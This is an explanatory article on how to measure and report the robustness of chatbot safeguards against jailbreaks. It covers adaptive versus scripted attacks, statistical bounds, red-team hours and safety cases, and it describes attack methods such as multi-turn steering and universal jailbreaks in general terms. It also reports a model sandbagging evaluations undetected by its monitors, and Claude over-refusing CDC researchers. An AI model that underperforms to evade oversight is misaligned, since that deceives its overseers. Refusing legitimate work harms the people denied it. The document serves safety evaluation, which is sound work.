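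Reacting to refusals made little difference. The adaptive method did about as well as the open-loop path with a harmful ending, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the median intervals are identical on both lists. This is unsurprising because the adaptive attacker can detect only whether the target refused and can't write a new message. It also met few refusals, since GPT-oss-120B refused roughly 20% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 about 15%. Also, 50 conversations are too few to detect a modest difference.

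Wang and colleagues' certified intervals are guaranteed only for conversations drawn in the stated way. There are about 9 billion ways to choose five of 100 questions in order. If 1% of these sequences worked, a random draw would succeed one time in a hundred, while someone who knew which 90 million to choose from would succeed nearly every time. The intervals also don't cover messages outside the 100 or account for GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge.

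Covering a distribution is the right approach for a misuse estimate. If one of the distributions matched how a type of abuser behaves, its interval would be an interval for *s*ᵢ. But Wang and colleagues chose their distributions to represent plausible strategies and didn't fit them to records of real abusers.

The opposite approach is to cover every attacker, but only for a narrow set of messages. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) look for a lower limit on the chance that a chatbot stays safe against the best possible adaptive attacker. Their attacker reads everything but can only make small edits to given messages, up to five characters in most tests. The formal guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases a request or changes the subject. Even under this restriction, the simplest limit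 weakens quickly as the conversation gets longer. If a chatbot is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of staying safe on each turn, the guarantee for 20 turns is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Liu and colleagues get better limits by assuming that conversations stay within a few safe regions most of the time, but they have to estimate from samples how well that assumption holds.

### When every attempt fails

In the table of C3LLM results, an interval of 0.0–7.1% is what 50 conversations without a success produce. Zero successes never prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *s*, all *n* independent trials fail with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

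$$s_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 50 trials, this limit is 5.8%. The Clopper–Pearson figure is slightly higher because it allows for errors in both directions.

A tester needs about 600 trials without a success to rule out a success rate of 0.5%. A script that works 0.5% of the time would produce no successes in three out of five tests of 100 trials each. Even after 600 trials without a success, there could be about 50 successes if 10,000 people each tried once.

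For an adaptive attacker, a trial is a whole campaign. If someone spends a week sending 600 messages, each based on the last reply, and never succeeds, that counts as one failure, not 600. If ten such people all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, 52 of the 200 persistent people in the earlier example would succeed. Adaptive tests by skilled people are expensive, so testers often have the fewest trials for the attackers who may matter most.

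The trials also need to resemble the cases the tester cares about. Sending six requests 100 times each produces 600 results but little information about how the chatbot would respond to a seventh request.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Some abusers can automate their attempts, but testing every request thousands of times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the results of many tries from a few. Simply putting each request's measured success rate into the repeat formula would give any request that failed in all 100 tries no chance of ever succeeding.

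Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success rates of the different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain the number of successes for each request. The share of requests that survive *N* tries then shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −α. If a tester has already measured the success rate for *n* tries, the prediction for a larger number *N* is

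$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Ten times as many tries would cut the share that still fails from 40% to 16%, a factor of 10⁰·⁴, or about 2.5. The predicted ASR@1000 is therefore 84%.

The researchers tested the method on HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two targets and two judges. Its predictions of ASR@1000, the attack success rate within 1,000 tries, were based on 100 tries and were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. An attack that randomly alters letters reached 92.6% against GPT-4.1-mini, where the new method had predicted 89.4% and the obvious one 77.2%.

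The ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. The letter-altering attack did worse than a trained attack called ADV-LLM when each had one try, but overtook it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A developer who ranks attacks by a single try may therefore prepare for the wrong one if abusers can automate their attempts.

A beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds, but a filter may always block some of them. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which a share of requests can never succeed, so the curve levels off below 100%. But 100 failed tries aren't enough to tell whether a request is impossible or just very hard, since a request with a 0.1% chance of success per try would fail all 100 about 90% of the time.

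The method doesn't cover an attacker who learns, because it assumes that the tries for each request are independent and have a fixed chance of success. It therefore treats a thousand tries at once the same as a thousand in a row. In the ten-state example, the adaptive attacker's first message never succeeds and the second always does, so a prediction based only on first messages would be zero, however many were tested. Predictions can fail in the same way in real cases, as in the prompt injection contests where only attackers who could see their history succeeded.

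The method can still work for an adaptive attacker who starts from scratch each time, if the tester counts each complete conversation as one attempt. It then predicts the effect of more conversations, but not of longer ones. Bans and updates can make it overestimate the risk, because a company that notices the first hundred attempts may block the next nine hundred.

### Measuring effort by the conversation

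Estimating the chance of success within a budget requires a unit of effort. Turns and tries are easy to count, but a turn can be anything from a short question to a long, carefully built story. Burden and colleagues suggest two other measures. Conversational length is the total length of the user's messages. Conversational complexity is roughly how much information someone would need to write them, given the conversation so far.

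Strictly, complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the messages, which nobody can calculate in general. The researchers estimate it from the probability that a language model assigns to each message:

$$CC\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p\,(u_i\mid h_{i-1}).$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the user's *i*-th message and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the conversation before it. The less predictable a message is, the more it adds to the conversation's complexity. In one illustration, a single coded message of 128 bits has an estimated complexity of 134. A plain two-message conversation that leads to the same kind of answer is longer, at 504 bits, but has a lower estimated complexity of 115. Burden and colleagues worry most about harmful answers that people can reach through conversations that are both short and simple, because ordinary users could have them without much skill.

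To use complexity as a budget, a tester would look for the simplest conversation that gets a given harmful answer. A search can find only the simplest one among those it tries, so a chatbot may always be easier to misuse than the result suggests. Complexity also overstates the effort of pasting, since a jailbreak full of strange text scores high but takes seconds to copy from a forum. It understates the effort of adaptive attackers, because the score of a successful conversation leaves out the failed ones the attacker learned from. Measuring hours spent, as in Clymer and colleagues' tests, would include both the search and the copying.

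## What can a developer claim about a deployed chatbot from each kind of test?

When a script gets a harmful answer from a deployed chatbot, the developer learns that anyone who sends those messages has some chance of getting that answer, however little skill went into writing them. When the script fails, the developer learns only that this script doesn't work, or doesn't work often. A failed adaptive attack is more informative because the attacker will have tried many different messages, but it supports a claim only about attackers with no more skill, time or access than the one in the test.

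Someone using a programming interface can delete a refusal from the conversation before continuing, as Novikova and colleagues' attacker did, but someone using the ordinary chat app usually can't. If testers fail to misuse the chatbot through the app, that is therefore only weak evidence that customers using the programming interface would fail too.

| Result | What the developer can claim | What remains unknown |
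|---|---|---|
| A script succeeds | People who send this script can get this answer from this version | How many people will find the script and use it |
| A script fails | This script rarely or never works on this version | Whether other scripts work, or a reworded version of this one |
| An adaptive attacker succeeds | Someone with this skill, access and budget can get the answer | How many abusers would make the same effort |
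| Many adaptive attackers fail | Similar attackers with the same budget will usually fail | What better or more patient attackers could do |

A claim based on a fixed test can be impressive but narrow. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This figure is useful for that technique, but a new technique might get through every time. The average also doesn't show whether the remaining cases are a few requests that always get through or chance successes that anyone could get by retrying.

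### What system cards report

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card or safety report, usually published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates fixed from adaptive jailbreak tests. For the fixed test, OpenAI had other models write prompts about biology, violence and hacking that were meant to get past earlier GPT models. The score is the share of these attacks that Astra refused. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which helps show whether Astra had learned to do more than recognise familiar attacks.

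In the adaptive test, the attackers read Astra's answers and change their strategy over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts, so the score is one minus the attack success rate (ASR@N) and depends on how many attempts the attackers get. OpenAI reports how the score changes as *n* grows.

OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product, so neither score is a success rate for the chatbot people use. OpenAI expects the product to be much harder to jailbreak, which is probably right. The model's behaviour may also change during an abuser's attempts, because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when its systems have flagged a user as potentially high risk.

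The fixed test can also make progress look bigger than it is. OpenAI points out that older models score poorly on these prompts because the prompts were designed to make them fail. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail, independently, on 10% of a large pool of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts on which the old model failed, the old model's failure rate is 100% and the new one's is 10%, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI reports separately that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much of that difference is real improvement depends partly on how OpenAI chose the set.

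For a prompt injection test reported in the card, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its earlier competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with safeguards on, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Gray Swan had collected the attacks beforehand, these figures account for repeated attempts but not for an attacker who adapts.

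Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) also reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single messages than Opus 5. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer who reported only an average of these results would have hidden both the improvement and the declines.

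Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, the same conclusion it had reached about Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier. This doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and how reassuring it is depends on who searched, for how long and with what access. In some tests as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but Anthropic had turned off the extra safeguards it uses in production, so that result probably overstates the risk from the product.

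Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A test of Fable's safeguards therefore doesn't support claims about what a Mythos customer could do with the same model.

Google DeepMind publishes its evaluation results and mitigation plans in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Kramár and colleagues at Google have also published a test with a fully specified attacker.

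### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have faced some of the longest published attacks on safeguards meant for real products. Anthropic generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that screens the user's input and another that screens the answer as the model writes it. The input classifier also looks for attempts to get around the output classifier.

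The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the safeguards. None of them found a method that got answers to most of the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

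Combining these results into one claim would be a mistake because they come from different versions. The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The more permissive version that followed could be easier to attack, and the 3,000 hours of testing don't show how much easier. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a chatbot protected by the classifiers. After roughly 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

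In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a new generation of classifiers that judge each answer in the context of the whole conversation, whereas the previous ones examined answers in isolation. Context matters because an adaptive attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns so that no single answer looks dangerous. Classifiers that need little computing power screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to ones that need more. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got all eight target questions answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers.

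An attack that got good answers to seven of the eight questions would still have counted as a failure. This rule makes sense if someone needs all eight answers to cause harm, but not if any single answer is dangerous. The abstract's claim of "strong protection against universal jailbreaks" is therefore narrower than a claim of protection against all jailbreaks.

If an attacker has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour, the earlier rule for zero successes applies to hours as well as trials. After 1,700 hours without a success, the highest plausible rate is about 3/1,700, or one jailbreak per 567 hours of work. At that rate, someone who spent 40 hours would have about a 7% chance of finding one.

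The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful because adaptive attackers learn, and they may be much more productive in their hundredth hour than in their first. If 17 people each worked for 100 hours and failed, that would be good evidence about patient attackers. The total would be the same if 170 people each worked for ten hours, but nobody would have tested what an attacker can do beyond ten hours. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the hours each person worked as well as the total.

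### Why measure effort?

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute compared how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed about ten minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

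A success rate would not have shown this improvement, because an expert could eventually find a universal jailbreak for both models. But finding one for the second model took about 40 times as long, which would stop many people with less skill or patience.

A universal jailbreak also makes the ordinary attack success rate hard to interpret. Nearly every request fails until an attacker finds one, and nearly every request succeeds afterwards, so the average over the whole test depends mainly on how long the tester continued after the discovery. The time taken to find the jailbreak doesn't depend on this, and a developer can compare it directly with how much time an abuser would be willing to spend.

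However, if the first person to find a jailbreak shares it, others can use it without repeating that effort. A developer who reports effort should therefore also report how long shared jailbreaks usually work before the company finds and blocks them. A seven-hour delay for the first attacker would do little to prevent misuse if the jailbreak then worked for everyone for six months.

It is also hard to estimate from an expert's hours how long anyone else would need. A beginner might take ten times as long or never succeed, while an automated attacker might need little human time but a lot of computing. Money may be a better unit for automated attacks. Timm and colleagues, for example, spent $58 to break Grok 4.5. Any average has to include the testers who gave up, counting the hours they worked as the minimum they would have needed to succeed.

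### Five turns against three chatbots

Cisco's researchers tested commercial chatbots in July 2026 with a very different limit. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions.

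Cisco's test and the test of Anthropic's classifiers set different standards, so their results need not conflict. Getting some information about biological weapons is much easier than getting eight detailed answers with a single method. "Within five turns" also describes only the length of a successful conversation, and an attacker could have had one conversation or a hundred before finding one that worked. Cisco's result supports the claim that all three chatbots had a weakness that an adaptive attacker could exploit in a short conversation, but not an estimate of how often such conversations succeed or how dangerous the answers were.

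The article's headline also gives success rates of up to 88%, which a reader could easily take as the rate for these three chatbots. The number matches the highest multi-turn rate in Conley and Chang's May report, 88.30%, which was for a version of Grok. The report's multi-turn rates were 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Even those figures don't measure rates for deployed chatbots. Conley and Chang tested base models through their APIs, without the filters and instructions that a product would add. They also selected difficult prompts, and they warn against treating the results as an estimate of real-world prevalence.

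Someone estimating how many people get a harmful answer needs the success rate per conversation or per person. Conley and Chang measured the rate per attack, and their conversations contained about 4.8 attacks each. The share of conversations with at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore be anywhere from about 11%, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to about 54%, if no conversation contained more than one.

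Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% in the same test. A claim about "Grok 4.1 Fast" that doesn't specify the setting could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

### A safety case, step by step

None of these results can show by itself whether a chatbot is safe enough to release. To decide that from test results, some developers write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of helping with serious harm. If the model is capable, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, and that argument depends on who might attack the safeguards.

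Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of the second kind for their hypothetical developer. It aims to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Experts conclude that the assistant can add serious risk in only one way, by helping novices along one particular route to large-scale harm.
2. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the safeguards, measures how long it takes to get a representative set of harmful requests answered. The developer sets up the test so that real novices would probably need at least as long.
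3. A second red team measures how much time a ban would cost.
4. A mathematical model converts these times into expected harm, using cautious assumptions.
5. The red team keeps searching after release. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.
6. The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

If every step holds, the risk stays below the limit. The first step assumes the attacker is a novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. This excludes experts, organised groups and governments, so the developer must separately justify the claim that the assistant wouldn't help these attackers enough to matter.

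The second step depends even more directly on the attacker. The developer must show that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices, have at least the same resources and have good reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them large sums for success, and give them no shares in the company. The red team must also avoid behaviour that would lead to a ban, as a real abuser would. The developer may not train the safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the same routine patching that the deployed chatbot gets, because the safeguards might learn to recognise these particular testers.

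The fourth step treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. Getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days. The chance *p* of causing harm then follows

$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In words, the novice makes the same progress as before but takes longer over it.

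Suppose a project needs 90 requests at three a day, and the red team's results imply that safeguards add 60 days. The project would take 30 days without safeguards and 90 with them. If every novice would spend 60 days but only one in ten would spend 90, the safeguards stop nine out of ten projects. But if real novices get past the safeguards twice as fast as the red team's results imply, the delay is only 30 days, the project takes 60, and the safeguards stop nobody.

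The public as a whole may find a jailbreak sooner than a red team that is better than the average novice. Suppose each of ten red-teamers has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, while each of 1,000 users who try has only a 0.5% chance. The red team then has about a 40% chance of finding one, and the public has a chance of over 99%. Many of those users may have no harmful aim, but some will post what they find.

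Clymer and colleagues have the developer pay rewards for reported jailbreaks, buy them on black markets when the price is low enough for a novice, and let the red team search the internet for others. They also simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the limit because large-scale projects are slow, so a one-month response is fast enough. In effect, the developer only has to claim that it can respond before anyone finishes using a universal jailbreak, not that nobody will find one.

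This argument is weak for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. The harm may be done before the company responds. The model also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. An adaptive novice might instead learn which requests get refused and find another route to the same goal.

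Their case requires the model to behave in tests as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by arguing that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That argument needs updating, because OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing when researchers push it to do so. This doesn't mean models do so in misuse tests. Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, which doesn't depend on whether the model can deceive.

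### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to safeguards robust enough to keep severe risks acceptable under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Their evaluators must try to get as much out of a model as realistic misusers could and examine how people might get around the safeguards. In most cases, independent outside evaluators must also test the model.

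The code doesn't prescribe a number of turns, hours or retries. A developer could hardly meet these commitments with old scripts alone, since realistic misusers can read a refusal and try again. But the developer still has to decide who the realistic misusers are, and a regulator challenging a result will mostly have to challenge that decision. Conley and Chang note a similar gap in the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, which require robustness testing but don't specify whether to use single messages or conversations.

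### Worst case or average case?

Clymer and colleagues' approach suits harms that are rare and catastrophic. One success may cause irreversible harm, and the people most likely to use an answer are also the most likely to persist. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so a claim that depends on their share of users would be unreliable. It is safer to ask what a capable attacker could do and how long it would take.

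For common and less severe harms, the average matters more. In the earlier example of 9,800 casual abusers and 200 persistent ones, halving the persistent group's success rate prevents 40 successes, while cutting the script's success rate from 0.5% to 0.1% prevents 39. The first change is far more valuable if only persistent people could use the answer to do serious damage. But if every success does the same modest harm, the two changes are about equally valuable, and the developer should prefer whichever blocks fewer legitimate requests.

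Safeguards can refuse many harmless requests. On a service with ten million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, the 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate from Anthropic's first classifiers would add about 38,000 refusals a day. A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set the safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, including sessions in which they are right to trigger. When the safeguards trigger, users get an answer from a less capable model, which inconveniences them less than a refusal would.

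Wrongly refusing a request can itself be dangerous. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A worst-case test would rate the safeguard higher for being strict and wouldn't measure this danger. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies without good reason.

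Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that average-case figures are even easier to misuse. A developer could make any success rate look tiny by adding millions of harmless conversations to the denominator. Developers have the records needed for an honest average, but the figures they publish from them often serve another purpose. For example, OpenAI's Production Benchmarks resemble challenging conversations from real use, and OpenAI says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Its tests of long conversations about mental health report the share of messages that are safe, so a conversation with one harmful reply in ten would score 90% even though the user received that reply.

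A developer can also vary the safeguards by user. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to high-risk accounts, and Anthropic handles access to Mythos separately. Both measures are meant to inconvenience fewer people. The developer then needs to test how well it sorts users, since an adaptive attacker may learn to look like a low-risk user or a legitimate researcher.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

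Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot "cannot be used to develop biological weapons" after an adaptive test in which 30 specialists each spent 40 hours trying and none succeeded. The announcement also covers other attackers, longer attempts and future versions of the chatbot, none of which the developer tested.

The 30 failures do support a statistical claim about similar specialists. Using the rule for zero successes, the highest plausible success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. An accurate version of the claim might read:

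> Between 5 and 30 October 2026, 30 paid specialists each spent 40 hours trying to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to at least six of eight questions about biological weapons. They used ordinary accounts in the chat app and could start new conversations freely. They saw every reply and refusal but no classifier scores. The test covered version 4.1 with refusal training, with its input and output classifiers switched on and account bans switched off. Two biologists who had no other part in the test compared every answer with one from the unprotected model. No specialist succeeded, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of similar specialists would succeed under the same conditions. The test did not cover teams, longer searches, the programming interface, or jailbreaks and product changes that appeared after 30 October.
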